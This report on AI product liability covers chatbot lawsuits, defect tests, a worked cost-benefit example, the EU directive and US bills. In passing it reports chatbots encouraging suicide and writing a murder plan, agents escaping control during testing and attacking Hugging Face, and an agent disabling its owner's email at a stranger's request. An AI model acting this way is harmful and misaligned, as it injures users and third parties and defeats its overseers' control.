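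A federal judge in California refused in April 2026 to pause a separate case against OpenAI over a murder-suicide. The decision concerned only timing, but it means that a federal court may decide whether ChatGPT is a product without waiting for the coordinated state cases. Other plaintiffs are bringing product claims over images. In *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings*, a woman alleges that a chatbot altered photographs of her into sexually explicit pictures at users' request. She sued the developer rather than the users, and her claims include strict liability for design, manufacturing and warning defects, according to National Law Review's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026). Her manufacturing claim looks the weakest, since nothing suggests that she encountered a faulty copy of the model.

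### The social media verdicts

The closest cases to have reached a jury concern social media. Hundreds of children, parents, school districts and state attorneys general have sued Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap in federal court, arguing that the companies designed their platforms to encourage compulsive use. Ulmer and colleagues explain that the plaintiffs based their main product claims on features such as endless scrolling, notifications and missing parental controls, not on what other users had posted. In a decision that Conway later cited, the judge considered whether each feature resembled something product law already covers, instead of deciding whether a whole platform was a product.

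A parallel group of cases in California's state courts produced the first verdict on this theory in March 2026. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent towards a young woman who had used their platforms since childhood. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70 per cent of the total. That month, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties for misleading the public about the safety of children on its platforms. Both companies said they would appeal.

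Neither jury found that a platform was a defective product. The judge in Los Angeles had dismissed the strict product liability claims in 2023 but let the plaintiffs continue with negligence, and New Mexico relied on its consumer protection law. The verdicts are good evidence that a jury will hold a technology company responsible for design choices, and that a plaintiff can reach a verdict despite Section 230 and First Amendment defences, but they provide little evidence that courts will apply strict liability to software.

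Section 230 should be less of an obstacle in a chatbot case than in one about Instagram, because the company's own model writes the chatbot's messages, whereas teenagers on Instagram mostly see other people's posts. The First Amendment may be a greater obstacle, because a chatbot flatters users only through what it writes, while endless scrolling works the same way whatever the posts are about.

### Florida and California

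Florida's civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, relies partly on product law. The state filed it in June 2026, and it is separate from the state's criminal investigation. Rinkerman lists ten counts. Two are strict liability claims, for defective design and failure to warn. Four allege unfair or deceptive practices under Florida's consumer protection law, and the others are for negligence, gross negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. If a court decided that ChatGPT was a service, Florida could still pursue the eight counts that are not strict liability claims.

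OpenAI moved the case to federal court in July, arguing that it raised questions of federal law, and Florida asked to have it sent back. By late September the case was before a state court in Highlands County, where Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, requested a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the state wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to bar minors in Florida from ChatGPT. The state also wants limits on the chatbot's use of the first person and on its efforts to prolong conversations.

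These requests go far beyond the compensation sought in an ordinary product suit. The request about the first person is also the most exposed to a First Amendment defence, because the court would be telling a company which words its chatbot may use. The state's lawyers argue that OpenAI has publicly endorsed restrictions of this kind. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) notes that the company had recently paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. A company that supports an industry-wide rule may still object to a court imposing it on one firm, and OpenAI replied that policies should apply to everyone.

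California's suit over the Hugging Face attack contains no product liability claim. The caption of *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* cites only the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising close monitoring and secure test environments while it tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. He also alleges that the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He wants civil penalties, the surrender of any profits from the conduct, and a court order changing OpenAI's practices (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

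California's consumer protection and nuisance claims suit a case in which an unsold prototype carried out most of the attack. A misleading promise about safety can break consumer law whether it concerns a product, a service or an internal experiment, and a nuisance claim concerns the danger to the public. California can therefore win without a ruling on whether AI is a product, and the same is true of much of Florida's case. Even large victories for the states could leave that question to the families' lawsuits or to the legislatures now considering bills to settle it.

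## What makes an AI model defective, and how can a victim prove it?

If a court rules that ChatGPT is a product, the families suing OpenAI will still have to show that it was defective and that the defect caused the harm. American judges often define "defective" by turning to the Restatements of Torts, summaries of the law written by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers and judges. The Second Restatement's product rule, from 1965, and the Third's, from 1998, define defects differently, which could matter a good deal for AI.

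### The three defects in a language model

A language model has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, for example because a file was corrupted during transfer to a new server or an engineer accidentally released a version without its safety training. Such cases will probably be rare. When a chatbot encourages a teenager's suicidal plans, Ramakrishnan thinks the flaw is probably in the design.

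A model's design includes the developer's training choices, such as which answers to reward, and the safeguards around the model. It plausibly also includes the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives the model before the user types anything. If the prompt tells the model to put great weight on pleasing people, and the model then endorses a user's delusions, a claim of defective design is fairly simple. The claim is harder if the prompt was fine and the tendency to please emerged in training. An automated search finds the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, so Ramakrishnan describes them as "discovered rather than designed". A court could still examine what the developer rewarded and why it released the model without a filter, since people made those choices.

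A failure-to-warn claim concerns risks the developer knew or should have known about, such as invented facts or emotional dependence on a chatbot. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), written from the defendants' side, predicts that these claims will depend on when and how often users see a warning, not just on whether the terms of service contain one. A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes does not warn a parent about the danger of a month-long conversation about suicide.

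The duty to warn can continue after a sale. Sharkey notes that the Third Restatement covers substantial risks that a seller discovers, or should discover, later. The duty suits chatbots well because a developer that hosts its own model can show every user a new warning within hours, while a carmaker has to write to owners.

### Two tests for a bad design

Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it does not perform as an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use, according to FindLaw's *The 3rd Restatement of Torts*. The test works well for extreme behaviour, since no ordinary consumer expects an AI homework helper to encourage suicide. It is less useful for a wrong answer about a drug dose, because some users expect a doctor's accuracy and others expect very little.

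The test can also fail people who never used the product. Ramakrishnan cites a case in which a third party turned fertiliser into a weapon and a victim sued the manufacturer. The court dismissed the claim because the victim could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. On that reasoning, a person attacked by a chatbot user would lose because the chatbot had met the attacker's expectations.

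*The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) reports that about half of US states have abandoned or restricted the consumer expectations test in favour of weighing risk against utility. The Third Restatement's version of the risk-utility test requires the victim to identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible design that would have reduced the harm at acceptable cost. Sharkey says few courts have adopted this demanding version.

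California's standard jury instruction requires victims to prove less. Once the victim shows that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what cost and other disadvantages that design would have had.

Comparing a chatbot as released with the same chatbot plus one more safeguard is more informative than comparing its total benefits with its total harms. The comparison of totals would nearly always favour the developer, because millions of people find chatbots useful. A victim's best evidence would be a safeguard that a competitor already uses, or one that the developer had and removed. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies similar reasoning to defamation. It would hold a developer liable if a defective design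 led its model to defame someone, but it treats a design as sound if no better one was available at the time.

### A worked example

*Operational Agency* (2026) connects the risk-utility test to Judge Learned Hand's formula. Under that formula, a company is careless if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. For AI, the precaution might be a content filter or human oversight. The figures below are invented.

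Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users and causes ten serious injuries a year, so each user's annual risk is one in a million. The developer could add a safeguard that recognises a crisis, stops the conversation and offers a helpline. It would cost $4 million a year and reduce expected injuries from ten to four. It would also interrupt 2 million harmless conversations, including those of novelists writing sad scenes, and each interruption would reduce the chatbot's value to the user by $5.

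If each injury causes a loss of $5 million, the safeguard prevents 6 × $5 million = $30 million of harm. It costs $4 million + (2 million × $5) = $14 million in total. Because this is less than the harm prevented, the chatbot is defective without the safeguard. Each row of the table changes one of the original assumptions.

| Change | Harm prevented | Running cost plus lost usefulness | Defective without the safeguard? |
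|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30m | $14m | Yes |
| Running cost is $25m, up from $4m | $30m | $35m | No |
| Safeguard prevents two injuries, down from six | $10m | $14m | No |
| It interrupts 6m harmless conversations, up from 2m | $30m | $34m | No |
| Each injury represents a loss of $2m, down from $5m | $12m | $14m | No |
| Chatbot has 1m users, but running cost stays at $4m | $3m | $5m | No |

With the other figures fixed, the verdict changes when the running cost passes $20 million, when the safeguard prevents fewer than about three injuries, or when it interrupts more than 5.2 million harmless conversations. The last row implies that a small company could leave out a safeguard that a large one must include, even though each of its users faces the same danger.

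The $5 figure is the easiest to dispute. The victim's lawyers could propose a gentler safeguard that asks the user a question before stopping the conversation, which would delay a novelist by only a few seconds. The developer would respond that people in crisis can also click past a question, so the gentler version would prevent fewer injuries.

Real juries rarely get such exact figures, so it matters who has to prove them. If nobody can tell whether the safeguard would have prevented two injuries or six, a developer in California may lose because it cannot justify its design, while in a state that follows the Third Restatement, the victim may lose on the same evidence.

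### Geistfeld's "perfection tax"

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, is the reporter for the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI. In his July 2026 article *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, he argues that the Third Restatement could penalise developers for adding safeguards. The argument appears in The ALI Adviser.

His argument begins with section 402A of the Second Restatement, which made sellers strictly liable for defective products. Lawyers widely assume that the section's drafters had manufacturing defects in mind. The Third Restatement adopted that assumption and defined a manufacturing defect as a departure from the product's design, and therefore from what the manufacturer evidently intended. Since nearly all malfunctions result from manufacturing defects, it defined malfunctions in the same way.

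This causes little trouble for an airbag, which its maker designs to inflate in response to particular physical triggers. An airbag that meets that specification has not malfunctioned, even if a passenger is still hurt. Developers, however, typically code AI safety measures as goals, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". The intended design is the safe outcome, so every harm the measure fails to prevent is a departure from that design. The developer is strictly liable however careful it was, even if nobody could have prevented the failure. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" on safety measures.

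In the worked example, the safeguard fails to prevent four injuries a year. If its specification is "stop conversations that lead to self-harm", the developer owes $20 million for those injuries, and the victims don't have to identify a better design. A competitor without a safeguard has no such specification to violate, so its victims have to win a design claim.

How much the tax discourages safety depends on how often victims win design-defect claims. On the original figures, the competitor's chatbot has a defective design, and if all ten victims prove it, the competitor owes $50 million, so adding the safeguard would still save it money. But if design-defect claims usually fail for lack of proof, the competitor can expect to pay very little, and the more careful company is worse off. The tax would also discourage safeguards that go beyond what the risk-utility test requires.

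Geistfeld's description of AI safety measures is questionable because engineers know that a filter will miss some harmful messages, and they choose how many to tolerate in exchange for blocking fewer harmless ones. A court could treat that error rate as the intended design, so an ordinary miss would not be a departure from the design. Ramakrishnan limits manufacturing defects to flaws in particular copies of a product, which would also remove most of the tax. Geistfeld's argument is stronger against a developer that has publicly promised that its model will never do something.

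He proposes returning to what he considers the original meaning of section 402A. Building on work by Michael Green, he reads the section as a warranty imposed by tort law, under which a product is defective if it malfunctions in a way that frustrates consumers' expectations. A victim would not need a contract with the seller, and the seller could not disclaim the warranty. A court would ask whether the safeguard performed more dangerously than consumers would expect. Consumers who have been adequately warned of a product's inherent dangers do not expect it to remove all risk, so harm alone would not prove a malfunction.

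The remedy handles the obvious cases well. A filter that misses an ambiguous remark in a long conversation might meet an informed user's expectations, while a chatbot that helps a child write a suicide note would not. But the remedy makes liability depend heavily on warnings. Although a developer could not disclaim liability outright, it could publish a warning so gloomy that users could hardly expect anything. Courts would have to decide whether the warning was adequate, perhaps for a user who was 14 or psychotic. Bystanders are a further problem because they never saw the warning. Judges in states that have restricted the consumer expectations test may also be reluctant to revive it.

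Ramakrishnan would instead add a malfunction rule to negligence law. If a model did something closely comparable to a serious crime or intentional wrong, or violated a clear expectation of safety, a jury could infer without further proof that the developer had been careless. The developer could respond with evidence of the care it took. This rule better avoids the perfection tax, because good safeguards would help the developer's defence, and it also protects bystanders.

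### Did the defect cause the harm?

A victim must show that the defect caused the injury, not just that the chatbot did. In the worked example, the safeguard would have prevented six in ten injuries, so each victim can argue that it would more likely than not have prevented theirs. If it would have prevented only four in ten, the design would still be defective without it, because $14 million would have prevented $20 million of harm. But there would be only a 40 per cent chance that the safeguard would have prevented any given victim's injury, so no victim could meet the usual standard of proof from those figures alone.

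Courts sometimes relax the standard to avoid such results. Ramakrishnan cites *Zuchowicz v. United States*, which held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Courts have also presumed that people would have followed a proper warning. These rules address much of Gabriel Weil's objection that victims will struggle to prove more testing would have prevented an injury, though judges do not have to apply them generously.

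Defects in chatbots are also hard to prove because a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. If a developer reruns the victim's prompts and gets harmless replies, that proves little, since a dangerous answer that appears once in 1,000 attempts will reach many people if millions use the product. An expert could run the conversation thousands of times with and without the proposed safeguard and compare how often the dangerous answer appears. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that fabricated legal citations can be a calculable result of a model's architecture and input, and so a foreseeable engineering risk. If so, a developer cannot easily dismiss them as unforeseeable accidents.

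The main dispute is often over the user's conduct. In the Raine case, OpenAI says that Adam was already mentally ill. Arnold & Porter expects defendants to point to other stresses in a user's life and to argue that misusing the model or getting around a safeguard should reduce or bar damages. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) proposes asking whether the user's instructions dominated the harmful output and whether the user circumvented reasonable safeguards. That test seems sensible when an adult spends an evening tricking a model into giving bomb-making advice. It would be a poor basis for excusing a developer whose crisis detector fails because a suicidal teenager claims to be writing a story, since the developer should expect such claims.

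A defect doesn't have to be the only cause of the harm. *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) reports that the jury in the Los Angeles social media trial found the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in the young woman's harm. Jurors can reach the same conclusion about a chatbot even if the user was already unwell.

Victims' cases are harder to win when the harm was a crime committed by a user. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit over the Florida State University shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A newer suit alleges that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a "personalized plan" for murdering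 him (Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*). If that is true, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that the danger was unforeseeable, because the request itself would have revealed the plan.

Ramakrishnan notes that a third party's crime does not automatically protect a defendant from liability if the defendant's carelessness made it possible. Florida's highest court held in 2008 that an organisation keeping anthrax had a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. A general-purpose chatbot is much less dangerous than anthrax, and most people who ask about guns are not planning a murder. The victim's case would be stronger if the gunman told the chatbot his intentions than if he asked only questions that a hunter might ask.

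### Models that other people have changed

A deployer may fine-tune a model, connect it to new tools or remove its filters, and each change gives the developer somebody else to blame. In an experiment described in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), an agent disabled its owner's email at another person's request. Those who might be responsible included that person, the owner, the makers of the agent software and the developer of the underlying model.

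Testing can separate some of these causes. If the original model refuses a dangerous request and the fine-tuned version accepts it, the deployer's changes probably made the difference. The developer may still be liable, however. Sharkey's argument about foreseeable downstream uses would cover an image generator whose developer learns that people are fine-tuning it on child sexual abuse material. Her test is which company could have prevented the harm most cheaply. This is often the developer, because it can change the model once for everybody, but a hospital that connects a chatbot to its prescription system is better placed to check that connection.

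Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest case. The developer cannot monitor conversations, withdraw copies or make users install a safer version. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* suggests that, with adequate warnings, responsibility could shift towards the people who deploy and use these models. It points out that weaker safeguards may be intentional and can help users whose legitimate requests other models refuse. Shifting responsibility this way is reasonable when the deployer has the skill to add safeguards. But it does little for someone harmed by an anonymous user, because the victim may have nobody but the developer to sue.

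Product liability may not apply to open-weight models, since it covers commercial sales and distribution. Ramakrishnan thinks it might cover a company that gives away a model to promote its other products, but almost certainly not a developer with no commercial motive. Negligence law could still apply to both.

Victims may also be unable to prove which model an attacker used. A developer that provides access through its own servers can keep records, but a downloaded model may leave none that the victim can obtain. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a perverse incentive to make their models downloadable, which is the riskier kind of release. Negligence law partly offsets this incentive, because a jury could find that releasing the weights was careless.

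### Who holds the evidence?

The conversation log is usually the most important record. It shows what the user asked, what the model answered and whether the user disclosed a danger. Users can often retrieve their own chats, and a user's family may find them on a phone, but the victim of a user's crime cannot get them in these ways. The developer or deployer may also hold information that never appeared on the user's screen, including the model version, the system prompt and any alerts from a monitoring system.

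Safety evaluations, the tests that developers run on their models, can show how often a danger occurred and that the company knew about it. If the developer tested a safeguard, the results may also prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. Evaluations can also help the defence. In the Raine case, OpenAI says that it tested GPT-4o, the model Adam used, for risks to users' mental health and that the model passed.

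Emails and meeting notes can show why a company rejected a safeguard or shortened its testing. The Raines allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o over the objections of some of its safety researchers. Internal messages supporting that claim could persuade a jury to award punitive damages. Arnold & Porter warns that internal documents without proper context often contribute more to such awards than the design decisions themselves, and advises companies to record the reasons for their decisions when they make them.

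Victims normally obtain these records through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. Some newer statutes let courts presume a defect if a company withholds that evidence. Victims also need experts to explain the records, and Ramakrishnan thinks such experts may be hard to find. Many independent evaluators used to work for the leading developers, may still own shares in them, and depend on their cooperation for access to models. Academics who want that access also have a reason to refuse to testify.

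### Do lawsuits bring out safety information?

Sharkey supports product liability mainly because it produces information about dangers. Clinical trials of a new drug cannot show how it will affect everyone who eventually takes it. Manufacturers therefore have to watch for problems after approval, and lawsuits give them another reason to do so. The Supreme Court has said that such suits "uncover unknown drug hazards" that a regulator with limited resources might miss. The regulator can then use this information to demand new warnings. Sharkey thinks the same process could work for AI while governments are still learning what rules to write.

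Ramakrishnan cites research by Conor Dwyer Reynolds that found that private lawyers' investigations had directly helped to start car recalls. Reynolds credits the risk-utility test in particular, because it makes the victim's side hire an engineer to examine the design. Generous rules for victims could therefore produce less information. If proving a malfunction is enough to win, the victim's lawyers have less reason to investigate what the company knew, although the prospect of punitive damages still gives them some.

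Ramakrishnan's strongest objection is that liability can also discourage companies from looking for dangers, because a victim's lawyer may later show a jury the record of any test they run. Drug companies have the same incentive, but regulators require them to run trials anyway. Sharkey's comparison with drugs is therefore best read as an argument for combining lawsuits with mandatory testing, which she ultimately recommends. Without required testing, lawsuits may reveal much about known dangers but make developers less willing to look for new ones.

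Critics also doubt that juries can judge model design. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) raises the problem of proving that a "black box" of billions or trillions of numbers is defective, and in an abstract on LexBlog, Geistfeld says many tort scholars think such proof will ordinarily be infeasible. But jurors don't need to understand every number. They decide whether a driver was careless without studying the driver's brain, and they can compare a chatbot's failure rates with and without a filter. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* asks whether there is a negligent way to release a system that can do so many kinds of mental work. A jury would struggle to answer that in general, but could probably decide whether a particular developer should have added a particular safeguard.

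A better criticism is that design instructions may direct jurors to the wrong evidence. A model's design may be sound even if employees ignore an alert about a user who is planning an attack. Victims can add a negligence claim, but Ramakrishnan worries that the design question will influence how jurors decide that claim. In a case about the Chevrolet Blazer, a California appeals court held that a jury could not find General Motors negligent in designing the car while also finding that the design was not defective. A judge in an AI case could reduce the risk by telling jurors that testing and monitoring are separate from design, and that a company can be careless in testing or monitoring a model that has no defect.

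## What do the new liability statutes change?

The European Union has settled through legislation some questions that American judges are still deciding case by case, such as whether software is a product. Its new product liability rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, and they explicitly cover AI systems. In the United States, some members of Congress have proposed similar laws and others want to shield developers from lawsuits, but Congress has enacted neither kind of law.

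### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces one from 1985. A directive binds governments, not companies, so each member state must write the rules into its own law and, apart from a few permitted choices, may not make them stricter or more lenient. If a government misses the deadline, an injured person there generally cannot sue a company under the Directive itself, although courts must interpret existing national law consistently with it as far as possible. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules. A later update can bring an old model under the new rules only if it changes the model substantially, for example by creating a hazard that the developer's original risk assessment did not foresee.

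The Directive's definition of a product includes software, whether it runs on the customer's device or over the internet by subscription. OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a "software based service" would therefore not help it in a European court. Information, however, is not a product, and the preamble gives the content of e-books and media files as examples. The EU's highest court had already ruled in 2021 that incorrect advice does not make a newspaper a defective product. In that case, a reader had sued an Austrian newspaper over a health column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes.

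A developer could argue that a chatbot's bad advice is information too. The victim would answer that the software produced the advice and no columnist wrote it. The victim has the better argument, because the preamble makes manufacturers responsible for products designed with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour". But European courts will still have to distinguish an app's design from the ideas it expresses, much as Judge Conway did in *Garcia*.

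The manufacturer is whoever develops a product, has it made, or sells it under their own name. A bank that offers a rented model to its customers as the bank's own assistant could count as a manufacturer alongside the developer. If the developer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue its importer or authorised representative. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it also becomes a manufacturer. The victim can collect the full sum from any liable company, and no contract or national law may limit that liability. The 1985 directive let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for injuries from identical items with the same defect.

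A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect. This standard resembles the American consumer expectations test, but it does not depend on what a particular buyer expected, so it protects bystanders better. Courts must consider how the product might learn after its release, the needs of its intended users, and foreseeable misuse, including by children. A product is not defective just because a better one is released later.

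Two of the Directive's provisions bear on Geistfeld's argument about safeguards. Under the first, a list of warnings cannot make an unsafe product safe, so a developer could not escape liability by warning users of the danger. Under the second, if a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, as with the preamble's example of a smoke alarm, a court must take into account any failure to do so. A court that applied the same reasoning to a self-harm filter could bring back some of Geistfeld's "perfection tax", though the failure would be only one factor among several.

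Victims can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological damage. They can also claim for damaged property or data, with exceptions for professional use. Only human beings can claim, and they cannot claim for financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination alone. Jake Moffatt could not have used these rules to recover his airfare from Air Canada because his loss was only financial, and Hugging Face, as a company, could not use them against OpenAI even if the prototype had been on sale.

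### Proof and defences

A victim who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which can include documents the company has to compile for the purpose. The court must keep the request proportionate and protect trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company does not comply, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned. Once the victim has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury if defects of that kind typically cause such injuries.

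The most important presumption for AI applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The victim then only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and victims can use the presumption without explaining how the system works. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

The presumption helps European victims more than it would help American ones. The preamble notes that national courts often demand "a high degree of probability", a higher standard than American civil courts require. If European judges read "likely" as more than 50 per cent, the presumption will give victims roughly the same standard of proof that American victims already have. It would not help the victim in the earlier example who can show only a 40 per cent chance that a safeguard would have prevented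 the injury.

A company can defend itself by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service, or that the defect arose after release. The second defence is not available for defects in software that the company still controls, or for a failure to supply necessary safety updates. A developer that hosts its own model therefore remains responsible as the model changes. A company also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available, but its own ignorance is not enough. Countries may remove this defence for particular kinds of product. Once outside researchers have published a way to make a model dangerous, a developer that keeps the model running will find this defence hard to use.

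In Europe, a third party's conduct does not reduce a company's liability if a defect in its product also caused the damage, though the victim's own fault can. OpenAI would not owe less merely because a user committed the crime, but the victim would still have to show that a defect in ChatGPT contributed to the damage.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its maker supplies it outside any commercial activity. A company that charges for such software, or collects users' personal data for purposes beyond improving it, loses the exemption. If a company builds a volunteer's free software into a product it sells, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for the defects.

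It is less clear how this applies to a large developer that gives away an open-weight model to attract customers to its other services. The Directive covers free products supplied in the course of business, such as those given away in a sponsoring campaign, which suggests that the developer would be liable. Many open-weight models also have licences that restrict their use, so they may not fit the preamble's description of open-source software as free for anyone to use, modify and redistribute.

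### The directive that the EU abandoned

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to cover fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not foresee agreement on it. Opponents had argued that the revised product rules and the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems directly, made the directive unnecessary.

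That argument holds for a chatbot user with a psychological injury, who can use the product rules, but not for businesses, people who lose money, or applicants rejected by a biased hiring system. These claimants have to rely on national fault law or more specific statutes, without the presumptions that the withdrawn directive would have given them.

### The same injury in Europe and America

Suppose a woman with a history of psychosis subscribes to a chatbot made by a Californian company. Over several weeks, the chatbot agrees with her that her medication is poisoning her. She stops taking it, relapses, spends two months in hospital and loses her wages. Nobody outside the company can tell why the model behaved as it did. The table compares her claim under the Directive with one in an American state that follows the Third Restatement's demanding rule on design defects.

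| Step | Under the Directive | Under ordinary state law |
|---|---|---|
| Is the chatbot a product? | Yes, though the company may argue that the advice was information | Unsettled; if it is a service, she must prove negligence |
| Does the injury count? | Yes, if doctors recognise the psychological damage | Yes if a court treats the relapse as an illness, but many states restrict claims for purely emotional harm |
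| How does she get evidence? | Proportionate disclosure, with a presumed defect if the company fails to comply | Discovery, which includes questioning employees under oath |
| How does she prove a defect? | The chatbot was less safe than the public may expect; a likely defect is enough if proof is too difficult | She must identify a reasonable alternative design |
| How does she prove causation? | The court presumes it if relapses typically follow from such a defect | She must show that it is more likely than not |
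| What can she recover? | Her financial losses, plus pain and suffering if national law allows it | The same, and possibly punitive damages |

She is more likely to win in Europe, mainly because of the first and fourth steps. The American law professor Ryan Calo told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026) that US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. She would then have to show that the company was careless, and the industry has few settled standards of care. Her case would be easier in California, where the company would have to justify its design.

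A plaintiff's win could be worth more in America than in Europe. Half of the Los Angeles jury's award against Meta and Google was punitive, and most European countries don't award punitive damages. American lawyers also commonly take injury cases for a share of the winnings, while in much of Europe the losing side pays the winner's costs. A developer could reasonably worry more about an American suit, even if it would probably win that suit and lose a European one.

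### Britain and India

Britain has left the EU but still uses a law based on the 1985 directive, the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The Act defines a product as goods or electricity, so it is uncertain whether an online chatbot qualifies. In 2025 the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, began reviewing whether the Act suits digital products and AI. Until Parliament changes the law, the woman in the example would probably have to prove negligence if she sued in Britain.

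India's Consumer Protection Act 2019 makes the distinction between products and services matter less. Its product liability chapter covers manufacturers, sellers and service providers, so a chatbot company could face a claim whether its chatbot counts as a product or a service. A service provider is liable for a faulty service or inadequate warnings. But the Act defines a consumer as somebody who pays, or promises to pay, for goods or services. A subscriber would qualify, but a person using the free version might not, and a bystander would have even more difficulty.

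### The AI LEAD Act

The main product liability bill in the US Congress is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. In his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car, whose maker a parent can sue. According to PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, Peter Welch, a Democrat from Vermont, joined as a sponsor in March 2026. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

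The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* treats every AI system as a product and lets victims hold a developer liable on four grounds. They can show that the developer designed the system carelessly, that it failed to give adequate warnings, that it broke an explicit promise, or that the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when sold or distributed. The developer is strictly liable on the last ground, even if it took "all possible care". A system that violates a safety statute counts as defective with respect to the risks the statute addresses, but a system that complies can still be found defective.

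The bill defines a system's design to include its training data, its testing and any "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in it. A developer therefore could not avoid liability by arguing that it had discovered the harmful behaviour rather than designed it, an argument that Ramakrishnan's phrase about model weights might suggest. The bill also covers a wider range of harms than Europe's list, including financial and reputational injury and emotional distress, so the software maintainer whom a coding agent attacked in print could sue.

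Under the bill, a victim who alleges negligent design has to prove that a reasonable alternative existed, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. Oddly, the bill does not repeat this requirement for strict liability, so the strict claim might be easier to prove in every way. Victims would naturally bring both claims. A judge might decide that Congress could not have intended this difference and require proof of an alternative design for both.

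A deployer is liable as a developer only if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. Otherwise, a court must dismiss the deployer once a solvent developer is available to pay. If the developer is insolvent or out of reach, the deployer owes whatever the developer would have owed. A bank that rents a model would therefore have good reason to check the developer's finances as well as the model.

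Under the bill, the US attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals could sue in federal court. They could seek compensation, legal fees and orders to change a company's conduct, and the US attorney general could also seek civil penalties. The bill does not list companies among those who could sue, although its headings refer to harm "to business or consumer" and its definition of a claimant includes corporations. Hugging Face might therefore have no right to sue under the bill as written. Its claim would also be difficult because the bill's design rules assess a system as of the time the developer sold or distributed it.

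People would have four years to sue after they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. The bill would apply to any suit filed after its enactment, including suits over earlier injuries. States could keep or pass stronger protections.

### The CLAIM Act

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. A discussion draft invites comment before a member formally introduces a bill. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers of AI agents. These third parties could include people who never used the agent or agreed to its terms of service. The remedy is damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp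 Down On AI Harms*.

The liability standard is the most important part of Trahan's draft. Developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). This goes further than the civil half of a bill by Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, which would make developers liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. The senators' bill also carries criminal liability, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Under Trahan's standard, OpenAI could not have answered a claim over the July attack by pointing to its tests of the isolated environment, and the victim would not have needed to find out what OpenAI's engineers knew in May.

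Several states are considering product liability bills. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* mentions Illinois and New York, and the Future of Life Institute is offering its model bill to other states.

### Safe harbours

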